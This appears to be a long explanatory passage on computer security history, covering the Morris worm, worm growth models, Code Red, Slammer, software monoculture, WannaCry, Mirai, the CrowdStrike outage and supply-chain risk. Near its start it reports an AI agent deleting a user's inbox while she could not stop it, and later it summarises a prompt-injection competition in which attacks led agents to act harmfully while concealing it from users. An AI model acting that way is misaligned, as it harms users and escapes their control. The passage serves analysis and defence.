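Community defense also needs enough defenders. Zittrain acknowledged that Wikipedia's defense works only while more people and tools repair pages than vandalize them. AI agents may change that balance. Willison (2026) describes evidence of agents editing Wikipedia's practice pages, called sandboxes, and sending hundreds of thousands of queries to a related database. He guesses that most of this came from agents being trained for research tasks. According to Dash, agents also burden open-source projects with a constant stream of poor code that looks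 legitimate. Someone still has to read that code, even if it contains no malware.

### How the forecast turned out

The first iPhone went on sale on June 29, 2007, and Zittrain made it the symbol of a locked future. Steve Jobs told developers they could write web pages for it, but few of them were happy with that. In July 2008, Apple opened the App Store. By January 2010, developers had written more than 100,000 apps and users had downloaded over three billion copies. Grimmelmann and Ohm think this counts against Zittrain's forecast but confirms that outside contributions are valuable, since even Apple wanted them.

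The App Store also gave Apple the kind of gatekeeping power Zittrain had warned about. A developer with an unusual idea could reach millions of people through the store, but Apple had to approve each app and could disable one remotely after a user had installed it. Apple turned down a dictionary because it contained swear words, and it kept out Google Voice, which competed with the phone's own features.

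This arrangement worked partly because of the sandbox, which Bishop had noted in the Netscape browser. On a phone, it limits an app to its own files and whatever else the user allows. Zittrain foresaw that operating systems might confine unapproved programs this way, but he was too pessimistic in thinking it would turn the PC into an appliance. Sandboxes made it safer to try a stranger's app, and web browsers are more open than phones because no company has to approve the programs they run.

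PCs moved part of the way toward the phone model. Since 2012, Macs have by default blocked downloaded programs that lack a signature from a developer registered with Apple, though owners can override the block. Code signing uses cryptography to show who released a program and whether anyone has altered it since, but it cannot show that the program is harmless.

Automatic updates also became normal. They repair flaws on machines whose owners would never have installed a patch, while leaving those owners free to run other software. Grimmelmann and Ohm use them to separate tethering from closure to outside programs, which Zittrain tended to combine. A PC that updates itself is "tethered," because its maker can change it from afar, but it is still open to outside programs. By contrast, nobody could modify the car navigation units of the time, but few of them contacted their makers. Much of what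 worried Zittrain, such as Amazon's deletion of copies of *1984* from customers' Kindles, came from tethering, which concerns who has power over a device more than how much people can invent with it.

According to a Carnegie Endowment biography of Zittrain, he predicted in the book that general-purpose computing on users' own machines would end and new gatekeepers would emerge. The gatekeepers did emerge, but general-purpose PCs survived alongside them, much as Post expected. Regulators have not always favored locked devices either. Since 2024, European Union law has required Apple to let iPhone users there install apps from competing stores.

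Zittrain has since called for control over AI agents in an article in *The Atlantic*, which the Lawfare podcast *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* discusses (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). He thinks of agency as a set of dials that designers can turn up, so a system can be more or less of an agent (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2024). In a 2026 interview with Harvard Magazine, *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government*, he points out that software companies do not bear the full cost of insecure software. He says that if AI models that find flaws leave everyone exposed, that could prompt governments to be less hands-off. In 2008 he had put more hope in volunteers, partly because he feared that regulation would discourage amateurs from sharing their work.

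Early adopters of agents have shown little of the preference for safety that he predicted. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that many users of OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on their own computers, have left its control page exposed to the internet. Meta's director of AI safety installed it too. When it began deleting her inbox, she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

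## Self-propagation: the Morris worm and the speed of later worms

In 1988 the internet linked about 60,000 computers, most of them at universities, companies and government laboratories. On the evening of November 2, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that by morning was running on machines across the United States. The worm had no payload, but it made so many copies of itself that many of the machines slowed to a crawl.

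### Four ways into a machine

The worm could infect only Sun 3 and VAX computers running a version of Unix derived from Berkeley's. On a VAX, it could get in through the overflow in the finger server until administrators installed a corrected version.

The worm also used a debugging mode in Sendmail, the program that handled email on most of these machines. The mode, which many administrators had left on, let a message go to a program instead of a person so that testers could check that mail was arriving. The worm used it to run commands on the receiving machine. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, report that several people had told Berkeley about the setting during an earlier release, but the next release still had it on by default.

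The worm also got in by guessing weak passwords. Unix scrambled its users' passwords but kept the results in a file that anyone on the machine could read. The worm scrambled its own guesses and looked for matches, which left no trace in the security logs. It started with obvious guesses, such as the account name or the user's last name spelled backward. Then it tried a list of 432 words, followed by the machine's spelling dictionary. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that some sites found the method quickly broke more than half their passwords.

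Finally, the worm exploited trust between machines. To save typing, users could list accounts on other machines that were allowed to log in to theirs without a password. If Ann's account at one laboratory trusted her account at another, a copy of the worm running under her name at the second could log in to the first. Berkeley published fixes for finger and sendmail within two days, but trusted logins were harder to give up because people relied on them every day.

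The worm found its next targets in the same lists and in files that showed where users forwarded their mail, so it spread along existing paths of sharing, much as Cohen had described. It also had a routine for attacking random addresses, but Eichin and Rochlis never saw that routine work when they ran the worm on test machines.

### Why the machines slowed down

Morris tried to hide the worm. It ran under the name of a common Unix program and deleted its files. It also restarted itself about every three minutes so that no single process built up a suspicious amount of running time. The worm checked for other copies on the same machine, and if two copies found each other, one, picked at random, was supposed to quit.

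This rule failed for several reasons. One copy in seven skipped the check and stayed indefinitely. According to the appeals court that later heard his case, Morris designed it this way to stop administrators from protecting their machines with a fake copy. A copy due to quit also worked through many password guesses first, and it kept attacking other machines in the meantime. The check often failed altogether if several copies arrived within a few seconds of each other or if the machine was slow to respond. An overloaded machine was therefore more likely to accumulate further copies, which slowed it even more.

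Spafford thinks the one-in-seven exception was probably the main cause of the overload, and rough arithmetic supports him. One machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If all of them had succeeded, the exception would have left about 32 permanent copies even if the check had otherwise worked perfectly. Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on the timing errors. An earlier analysis, *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988), identifies another fault. When a copy ran out of distant targets, it tried to infect a neighbor on every pass through its main loop, so copies could multiply exponentially within one local network.

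Administrators could see the effect in the load average, which counts the processes waiting to run. On a gateway machine it was usually below 10 at night. The University of Utah's gateway was infected at 11:49 p.m., and its load average reached about 100 within the hour. Princeton's main computer reached 68 and crashed. The overload also alerted administrators to the worm. With a working check, the worm would have spread more slowly and might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

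### The response

At 2:38 a.m., Peter Yee at Berkeley posted a message to a mailing list that began "We are under attack." Less than an hour later, Andy Sudduth at Harvard, whom Morris had phoned, anonymously sent correct instructions for stopping the worm. Hardly anyone saw his message in time because it was stuck for 20 hours at a mail relay that was off the network for most of the crisis.

Shortly before 6 a.m., Keith Bostic at Berkeley sent out a fix for sendmail and suggested renaming the compiler. Renaming it stopped the worm whichever way it got in, because each new copy had to be built on the machine it was infecting. The sendmail fix alone did not work, since the worm could still get in through finger. A colleague of Bostic's had understood the finger attack by about 8 a.m., but his email about it went unread for more than 12 hours.

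Many sites disconnected themselves, which stopped new infections but also cut them off from the repair instructions. Sites that shut down only their mail did worse, because they stopped receiving warnings while the worm could still get in by other routes. MIT and Berkeley stayed connected and analyzed the program together. Reynolds says that most computers were free of the worm within 48 to 72 hours. Later that month, after an unrelated break-in on a military network, the Defense Department's research agency founded CERT, the response center which counted ILOVEYOU reports 12 years later.

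The number of machines the worm infected is known only roughly, as somewhere in the thousands. The usual figure of 6,000 began with an estimate for MIT. On the Thursday evening, MIT staff told a television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10% "a pure guess." Reporters applied it to the whole internet, and in some accounts the result became "at least 6,000." Spafford puts the share at less than 5%, or under 3,000 machines, though he does not show a count either.

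In January 1990 a federal jury in Syracuse convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris appealed, arguing that the government should have had to prove that he meant to cause damage. In 1991 the appeals court ruled that the government only had to prove that he meant to access the computers without authorization.

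### The growth equation

Several later worms picked addresses at random, which makes their spread easier to calculate. Suppose that N machines on the internet have the flaw a worm needs and that a share i of them already have the worm. Each copy tries s random addresses per second, out of the 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) that the internet's standard numbering allowed. One try finds a vulnerable machine with probability N/2^32, and that machine is still clean with probability 1 − i. Together, the iN copies infect iN × s × (N/2^32) × (1 − i) new machines per second. Dividing by N gives the growth of the infected share:

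di/dt = b i (1 − i), where b = sN/2^32

The constant b is the number of machines that one copy infects per unit of time at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine it finds is still clean. At that stage 1 − i is close to 1, so the infected share grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69/b (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Later, more and more tries are wasted on machines that already have the worm, and growth levels off. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

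i = e^(b(t − T)) / (1 + e^(b(t − T)))

Here T is the time at which the worm has infected half the machines. The curve is symmetrical, so the worm takes as long to go from 1% to 50% of the machines as from 50% to 99%.

### Code Red

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, a few weeks after Microsoft had released a patch. In the first version, every copy worked through the same list of supposedly random addresses. New copies mostly retried addresses that older ones had already tried, so the worm did not spread far. A corrected version appeared on July 19 and infected about 359,000 machines that day. It was programmed to stop spreading at midnight UTC and then flood the White House website with traffic.

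Staniford posted a first version of the model to a mailing list that same night, in *Code-Red* (2001), and called it "late night, hasty math." It held up well. In *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002), Staniford, Paxson and Weaver fitted the curve to the hourly number of Code Red connection attempts that reached one organization. They found that b was about 1.8 per hour, a doubling time of 23 minutes, and that the midpoint came just before noon, Central time.

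Later papers on the Slammer worm give Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes instead. Both figures can be roughly checked against the time the worm started spreading. Going from one machine to half of 359,000 takes about 18.5 doublings, or seven hours at 23 minutes each. Counting back from the time when half were infected gives a start at about 9:50 UTC. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) dates the rapid spread from 10:00. With a 37-minute doubling time, the worm would have had to start more than four hours earlier, unless its author released it on many machines at once. The 23-minute figure therefore seems closer for the early hours.

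The worm survived past its deadline on infected machines with inaccurate clocks, and it began spreading again on August 1, when its code allowed it to. This time b was only 0.7 per hour. Because the program had not changed, Staniford and colleagues inferred that N, the number of vulnerable machines, had fallen. Since b is proportional to N, slightly less than 40% of the original machines were still vulnerable. The model gave a quick estimate of how many owners had patched their servers, though it could not distinguish a patched server from one that had been switched off.

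### Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 5:30 UTC on January 25, 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched six months earlier. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, in the first minute, and puts the total number infected at 75,000 or more.

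We can calculate the scan rate from those two numbers. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds means that b is 0.69/8.5, or about 0.082 per second. (Moore and colleagues also quote an infection rate of 7 per minute, but that matches the number of doublings in a minute, whereas b is about 4.9 per minute.) Since b = sN/2^32, each copy must have tried about 0.082 × 4.3 billion / 75,000, or roughly 4,700, addresses per second.

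Moore and colleagues estimated from traffic that the average early rate was about 4,000, which agrees well with the calculated rate. Given the uncertainty in the doubling time alone, the calculated rate could be anywhere from about 4,200 to 5,300. The true N was also probably higher than 75,000, because the monitors recorded 74,856 infected addresses and could not detect all of them. An N of 88,000 would lower the calculated rate to 4,000. Zittrain's figure of 120,000 would lower it to 2,900, which is harder to reconcile with the traffic.

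By the same formula, each copy of Code Red tried only about six addresses per second. It had to open a connection and wait for a reply before it could attack, and most random addresses never reply. It ran about a hundred attempts at once but still spent most of its time waiting. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet, and the flaw it exploited let that packet infect a server without any exchange of messages. Each copy could therefore send packets as fast as its connection allowed. The fastest copy Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000 per second.

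Sixteen doublings turn one machine into 65,536, so Slammer needed slightly more than 16 to match the size of its target population. At 8.5 seconds each, that takes about 2 minutes and 18 seconds. Growth slows as uninfected machines become scarce, so according to the full equation the worm would have infected only half the servers by then and 90% of them 27 seconds later.

The real worm passed 90% within ten minutes, more slowly than the equation predicted, because b stopped being constant. Infected machines at one site usually shared a single link to the internet. Once a few copies had filled that link, more copies took capacity from the others without adding to the total number of scans. The worm's total output peaked at about 55 million scans per second, in just under three minutes. At 4,000 scans per second each, about 14,000 machines could have produced that, fewer than a fifth of the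 total. Unhindered growth from one machine would have reached 14,000 in about two minutes, so most of the later infections added little.

This protected few servers, because at 55 million tries per second, a packet hit any given address about every 78 seconds on average. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the network but came too late to prevent infections.

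Slammer, like the Morris worm, had no payload, so the full links also caused most of the harm. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists canceled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's ATM network, and problems with data-entry terminals at the emergency call center in Bellevue, Washington.

It also argues that fast scanning puts less popular software at risk. If only 20,000 servers had had the flaw, b would have been about a quarter as large and the doubling time about 32 seconds, but the worm would still have reached half of them in less than eight minutes. A small population used to offer some protection against random scanning, because a slow worm might take days to find enough victims, but it offered very little against a worm as fast as Slammer.

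### Recovery and the epidemic threshold

So far the model assumes that an infected machine stays infected. Suppose instead, as in the earlier model of PC viruses, that people clean infected machines at a rate r, so that each one keeps the worm for an average time of 1/r, and that a clean machine can catch it again. The equation becomes:

di/dt = b i (1 − i) − r i

When i is very small, this is close to (b − r) i, so the infection grows only if b is larger than r. This is the epidemic threshold. Equivalently, b/r, the number of machines that one infected machine infects early in the outbreak before someone cleans it, must be more than one. Above the threshold, the infected share settles at 1 − r/b.

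For the worms above, the threshold shows how quickly the average owner would have had to act:

| Outbreak | b | Early doubling time | Average cleaning time needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 19, 2001 | 1.8 per hour | 23 minutes | under 33 minutes |
| Code Red, August 1, 2001 | 0.7 per hour | 59 minutes | under 86 minutes |
| Slammer, January 25, 2003 | 4.9 per minute | 8.5 seconds | about 12 seconds |

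No group of administrators could have cleaned up after Slammer that fast. Above the threshold, cleaning computers without patching them is also frustrating. In 1988, the staff of MIT's Statistics Center kept removing the Morris worm from their computers, which kept reinfecting one another.

Patching, by contrast, removes machines from N and so lowers b. Suppose owners take a day on average to clean a machine. To keep Code Red from growing in July 2001, they would have had to lower b from 1.8 per hour to less than 1/24 per hour by patching nearly 98% of the vulnerable servers beforehand. If owners instead patch each machine as they clean it, the threshold at the start is the same, but the worm eventually runs out of machines to infect.

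### Networks with hubs

The threshold calculation treats all machines alike. This is reasonable for a worm that tries random addresses, because any server can reach any other directly. But a virus that spreads through address books or shared disks can travel only along existing links, and some people have far more links than others.

Let λ be the rate at which an infection crosses one link, divided by the rate at which machines recover. If every machine has k links, an infected machine infects about λk others before it recovers, so the threshold for spread is λ = 1/k.

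When some machines have many more links than others, the average number of links is a misleading guide to how an infection spreads. A machine with 100 links is 25 times as likely to catch the infection as one with 4, and once infected, it has 25 times as many chances to pass it on. Because links affect both catching and spreading the infection, the threshold becomes the average of k divided by the average of k², where k is the number of links a machine has. This assumes that machines link to one another regardless of how many links each has.

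Suppose that 99% of machines have 4 links and 1% have 100. The average is almost 5, so if the links were spread evenly, the threshold would be about 0.2. But the average of k² is about 116, so the actual threshold is about 0.043. An infection with λ = 0.1 would die out in the even network but persist in this one. If administrators protected only the well-connected 1%, the threshold would rise to about 0.29 and the infection would die out. Protecting a random 1% would make almost no difference.

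In a scale-free network, the number of machines with k links falls off as a power of k, so a few machines have very many links. In many such networks, the average of k² keeps rising as the network grows but the average of k does not, so the threshold spreading rate above which an infection can persist shrinks toward zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani concluded in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001) that infections can persist in these networks however slowly they spread. They later reported in *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* that the threshold also disappears in models where recovered machines become immune.

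Their theory offered an explanation for why early PC viruses often survived for years while infecting only a tiny share of computers. In the simpler model, a virus settles at 1% only if b exceeds r by about 1%. *The Spread of Viruses and Bugs in Self Organizing Networks* (2011) points out that there is no reason so many different viruses should all be just above the threshold. A scale-free network doesn't require this coincidence, because a weak virus can persist at a low level around the hubs.

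The result is weaker for real networks. Any real network has a largest hub, so its threshold may be very low but is not zero. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), a survey, also cites work in which certain patterns in who links to whom restore a threshold. And a virus that travels by diskette or email depends on how people exchange them, and evidence that the internet's wiring is scale-free does not establish that those exchanges are too.

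The practical lesson about hubs is more reliable because it does not depend on the threshold being exactly zero. The survey cites a model of a growing network in which immunizing 20% of the hubs prevented infection. Cohen's earlier measurements of sharing supported the same lesson.

### What the equations leave out

The growth equation fits Code Red and the first minutes of Slammer because both came close to its assumptions. Other worms did not. Code Red II, an unrelated program that used the same flaw in August 2001, made seven of every eight tries at addresses numerically close to its own. Nearby addresses often belong to the same organization, so a copy that got past a firewall could spread quickly among the machines behind it. The equation cannot describe this local spread because it uses a single b for the whole internet.

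Nimda, released that September, had at least five ways to spread, which differed in speed and in the barriers they faced. They included email, infected web pages and a back door that Code Red II had left on its victims. Within half an hour, Nimda traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory rose from almost nothing to nearly 100 connection attempts per second. Many firewalls let email through to the mail servers, which could not yet recognize the new worm.

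The Morris worm also violates the assumption in Staniford and colleagues' model that infecting a machine a second time makes no difference. Extra copies of the worm made a machine attack others faster until the load became too great. The equation also treats the early spread as smooth, but when a worm has only one or two copies, chance can delay it considerably, or somebody may happen to switch those machines off.

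The model also holds N fixed during an outbreak and treats each machine as either vulnerable or safe. These assumptions suit worms with one built-in attack, such as Code Red and Slammer, for which N depended on how many owners ran the targeted Microsoft software and had not installed an available patch. The assumptions fit less well for an AI-driven worm of 2026, which was much slower than Slammer but could work out how to attack different machines.

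## Software monoculture: many machines with the same flaw

The number of vulnerable machines, N in the growth equation, can reach hundreds of thousands because so many people run the same software. Security researchers call such a population a monoculture, after the planting of a field with a single crop. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Fred Schneider, 2008) defines a monoculture as an environment where most systems run apparently identical software for at least some services.

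A thousand identical computers form a monoculture even if they aren't connected, though no worm can then travel between them. A monoculture can also arise without market power, which is a company's ability to keep its customers from leaving. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) pointed out that most versions of Linux came with OpenSSH, a free program for logging in to remote machines. No company could force anyone to use OpenSSH, but a flaw in it would have affected a great many machines at once.

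### Why identical machines fail together

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), written by seven security specialists and published eight months after Slammer, made the best-known case against monoculture. It argued that an attack threatens a whole society only if it hits something irreplaceable, such as an emergency call center, or spreads uncontrollably from machine to machine. A government can guard a few irreplaceable systems but not every home and office computer, and nearly all of those computers ran Windows, which had 94% of American consumer sales in 2002.

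Organizations usually prepare for failure by keeping spare equipment. This protects against random breakdowns, because two machines rarely break at the same moment, but not against a worm that exploits a flaw both machines share. Geer and colleagues concluded that only different software could limit the damage, and they proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the machines in a government or a critical industry.

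Their paper also makes a separate attack on Microsoft's market power. They say Microsoft tied its programs tightly together to stop customers from leaving, and that this made Windows too complex to secure. From the volume of code, they estimated that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing systems. If that were true, Windows would be a poor choice even if only one person used it. A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft published the paper, though the association said in its introduction that the views were the writers' alone. Geer lost his job at a consulting company after the paper came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

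Geer and colleagues also said that risk was growing "faster than linear", meaning faster than the number of computers. Their support for this is weak. They start from rules of thumb about how a network's value rises with its number of users, and suggest that harmful communication grows along with the useful kind. One of their figures is also wrong. They calculate that 50% more users would multiply a network's value by 2.8 under Reed's law, which makes value proportional to 2 raised to the number of users. But under that law, going from 10 users to 15 would multiply the value by 32.

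A better reason is that an organization can keep working with a few broken machines, but not when all of them break at once. Suppose it has 1,000 machines and can do without 300 of them. Each operating system has a 10% chance per year of a flaw that disables every machine running it, and the systems fail independently.

| In one year | One system on 1,000 machines | Five systems on 200 machines each |
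|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 100 machines | 100 machines |
| Chance of losing any machines | 10% | 41% |
| Chance of losing more than half | 10% | 0.9% |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected shortage after using the 300 spares | 70 machines | 10 machines |

The expected loss is the same with one system or five. With five, failures are more frequent, but each usually takes down only 200 machines, a loss the organization can absorb. The expected shortage is therefore seven times as large with one system.

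The example gives every system the same 10% chance of failure. Common products probably fail more often, because attackers target them more and infections spread faster among them. The technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) called this the "monoculture penalty."

The example also assumes that a compromised machine does not endanger the others. If the machines trust one another's logins, as the machines that the Morris worm exploited did, an intruder who gets into one may be able to take them all. Five systems are then worse than one, because the intruder has a 41% chance of finding a way in instead of 10%.

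### WannaCry

WannaCry was a worm that encrypted the files on Windows computers and demanded payment to unlock them. It began spreading on May 12, 2017, and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that it locked devices at 34 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS), and at 595 doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts reported no infection but were disrupted, often because they had shut down their own email and other systems as a precaution. The NHS estimated that it canceled more than 19,000 appointments.

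Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, as the law firm Penningtons notes in *the National Audit Office investigation into the Wannacry ransomware attack*. The NHS's technology agency had sent urgent warnings to install it but could not make anyone comply. Most infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and only a minority ran the obsolete Windows XP. Properly managed firewalls would have protected even the unpatched machines.

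Shared software explains how one program could attack so many organizations, but which trusts escaped depended on patches, firewalls and luck. A researcher discovered that WannaCry tried to contact a particular web domain and would stop locking files if it got an answer. He activated the domain on the first evening, which stopped many copies because they all made the same check. Most of the trusts with locked devices were in regions that the worm had reached before then.

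The hospitals also show why simultaneous failures are worse than the same number of separate ones. Five of the 25 infected emergency hospital trusts had to send patients elsewhere. They could do so only because other hospitals were still working.

### Mirai

In 2016, the Mirai malware took over security cameras, video recorders and home routers and used them to flood websites with traffic. It got in by trying 62 common combinations of username and password, most of them factory defaults that owners had never changed. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) found that it infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. The number of infected devices then stayed at 200,000 to 300,000 before briefly reaching 600,000 in late November. One of Mirai's early attacks, on the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs, was among the largest on record at the time.

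The devices that Mirai targeted came from dozens of manufacturers and used several kinds of processor, so its author prepared a version for each kind. The devices were diverse by the usual measures, but their makers had all shipped them with guessable passwords. Buying from more brands would not have helped if every brand did the same. Market share still mattered somewhat, since a handful of large manufacturers strongly influenced which devices Mirai infected.

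Mirai's peak in November came from a new version that exploited a flaw in home routers. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* says the attack knocked more than 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline. The company soon patched its routers, which Antonakakis and colleagues consider the best explanation for the decline that followed. Uniformity helped the defenders here because one company could repair many similar devices. Nobody could do the same for the cameras, whose makers and owners were scattered across many countries. According to Censys, traffic from Mirai's descendants was still the third most common type of network-layer flooding attack in early 2025.

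### The CrowdStrike outage

The largest of these failures involved no attacker. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent its Windows customers a small file that described new signs of an attack. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices.

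CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crashes to a counting error. The company had defined this type of file as using 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never needed to read it. The new file required a specific value, so the program tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had missed the problem because it also assumed there would be 21.

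CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). This protected machines that had not yet received the file but did not repair those that had already crashed, so Microsoft published instructions for fixing them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were online.

The CrowdStrike outage affected less than 1% of all Windows machines. By that measure CrowdStrike was nowhere near a monoculture, but many of its customers run critical services. A product's share of the whole market can therefore be a poor guide to the harm it could cause. A more useful measure is the share of a particular service, such as an airline's check-in desks, that would stop if the product failed. The outage also shows that identical machines can fail together without infecting one another if they are connected to the same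 supplier.

Geer and colleagues' 50% limit would have helped here, because Macs and Linux machines were unaffected. CrowdStrike adopted an easier remedy afterward. It now sends such files to a small group of machines first and waits before sending them to more. If the first group had been 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, the error would have hit only 85,000. CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to the file because the company treated it as data, although it could crash a machine just as a program could.

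### The case for uniform systems

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Bruce Schneier (2010) revisited the argument he had helped to write in *CyberInsecurity*. He still thought monocultures were dangerous but saw three problems with the analysis. First, computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, patches and settings, so even the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity requires money and expertise, and he thought one system run by experts was far more secure than two set up by less skilled staff. Third, he said that two systems are little better than one, and contrasted them with the hundreds of varieties of potato that South American farmers grow.

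WannaCry supports his second point. Before the attack, the NHS inspected security at 88 trusts, and none passed. Organizations that could not keep Windows 7 patched would probably have struggled even more with several operating systems. RedMonk had similarly objected in 2003 that staff who add a second system must watch for flaws in both.

His third point is too strong when applied to outages. In the example of 1,000 machines, moving from one system to two reduces the chance of losing everything from 10% to 1%. The point is more convincing for break-ins, where an intruder may need only one weak machine. Bradner (2004) accepted that using ten unrelated operating systems would leave only about 10% of an organization open to any one flaw, but doubted that anyone could find more than three for personal computers. Diversity also gives less protection against a worm that can attack different systems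 in different ways.

The US Air Force faced this choice when it planned to put almost identical software on all its desktop computers. Schneider and his Cornell colleague Ken Birman held a workshop on the plan in 2007, and their report divides attacks into three kinds:

- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone set up a machine. A monoculture helps, because experts can prepare one careful setup for everyone.
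- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, since one error affects every machine.
- Trust attacks start from one compromised machine and use its standing to reach others. Diversity makes these worse by giving the attacker more kinds of machine to try first.

The report recommended going ahead with the monoculture, mainly on the belief that configuration attacks were the most common. It had no data to confirm this and said that the National Security Agency probably did. It also predicted that attackers would turn to technology attacks once the easy mistakes were gone, so it recommended that the Air Force add another kind of diversity.

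### Artificial diversity

Artificial diversity means making copies of the same program differ in ways that users never notice. The most common form is memory randomization, which places a program's parts at different memory addresses on each machine or each time it starts. To exploit an overflow like the one in the finger server, an attacker often needs to know those addresses. An attack that uses the wrong address usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. Microsoft built memory randomization into Windows Vista, and eWeek reported that Geer felt "total vindication."

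In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) call a monoculture combined with automated diversity "a very sensible defense." This approach keeps most of the savings of a monoculture because administrators still manage one product. But it protects only against some technology attacks, and only with a certain probability. A failed attack may still crash the machine, which may be nearly as bad as a takeover if the machine must keep running. The method also depends on keeping the random layout secret, and *N-Variant Systems* cites remote attacks that had already defeated several versions of the method. Randomization would not have stopped Mirai, which logged in with default passwords, or the CrowdStrike crashes, which were caused by a missing value.

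Identical software can help detect attacks. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis propose that many copies of one program share the work of monitoring for attacks, and that any copy that detects an attack warn the others. The more copies there are, the less monitoring each has to do. Geer himself later granted in ACM Queue that there are advantages both to having all computers alike and to having them all different.

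### Do shared AI models form a monoculture?

Many AI products run on models from a few companies. Products that use the same model share its weaknesses, though they differ in their instructions, tools and filters, much as Schneier's PCs differed in their settings. A customer who wants more protection can use models from several companies, but this works well only if an attack that succeeds against one model usually fails against the others.

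*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts at prompt injection. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

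The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on the other models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 but succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the cause is how developers train all large models to follow instructions.

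Models from different companies are therefore far from independent. Overlap of this size removes much of the benefit of diversity. Two systems that each have a 10% chance of failing will fail together 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 6% of the time if 60% of one system's failures also affect the other.

The competition probably exaggerates the overlap somewhat, since participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. They also knew more about each agent's task than attackers normally would. A weakness in a model is less definite than a flaw in ordinary software, because an attack that has worked once may fail when repeated on the same model. Developers can also reduce the problem. The same attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

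Because the results are uneven, a company that already uses a strong model gets little protection from adding a weaker one. The weaker model is unlikely to stop the attacks that beat the strong model, and it exposes the company to others that the strong model would have resisted. If the two agents trust each other's messages, an attacker may be able to use the weaker one to reach the stronger one.

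A second supplier is more useful against accidents. If a company makes a faulty change to a model it hosts for thousands of products, all of them may go wrong together, as computers running CrowdStrike's software did. Another company's model would not contain that change, so a product that could switch to that model might keep working.

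## Trusted channels: infection through software updates and packages

CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed 8.5 million machines because their owners had agreed to run whatever the company sent. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker exploits this kind of trust by taking control of a channel that delivers software or updates to the victims. The attack doesn't require a flaw in the victims' own machines, and a firewall that lets updates through will usually let a tampered one through too.

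### How one package reaches thousands of machines

Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are pieces of ready-made code for jobs such as formatting dates or drawing charts. Authors publish packages in a registry, where anyone can download them. The largest registry, npm, is for JavaScript and belongs to the code-hosting company GitHub. PyPI is a registry for Python. Almost anyone can open an account and publish.

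A package that other software needs is called a dependency, and dependencies usually have dependencies of their own. In this small example, each arrow runs from a package to something that uses it:

```
Dates ---> Calendar ---> Booking ---> clinic website, hotel website
Dates ---> Invoice -----------------> shop website
Sound ------------------------------> game
```

An altered release of Dates would reach the clinic's developers, who chose Booking and may never have heard of Dates. Suppose each of the four applications has its own 100 machines, used to write, test or build it. Altering Dates would expose 300 of those machines, plus the computers of the people who write Calendar, Booking and Invoice. Altering Invoice would expose only the shop's 100. The exposed group is Cohen's transitive closure, with packages in place of users.

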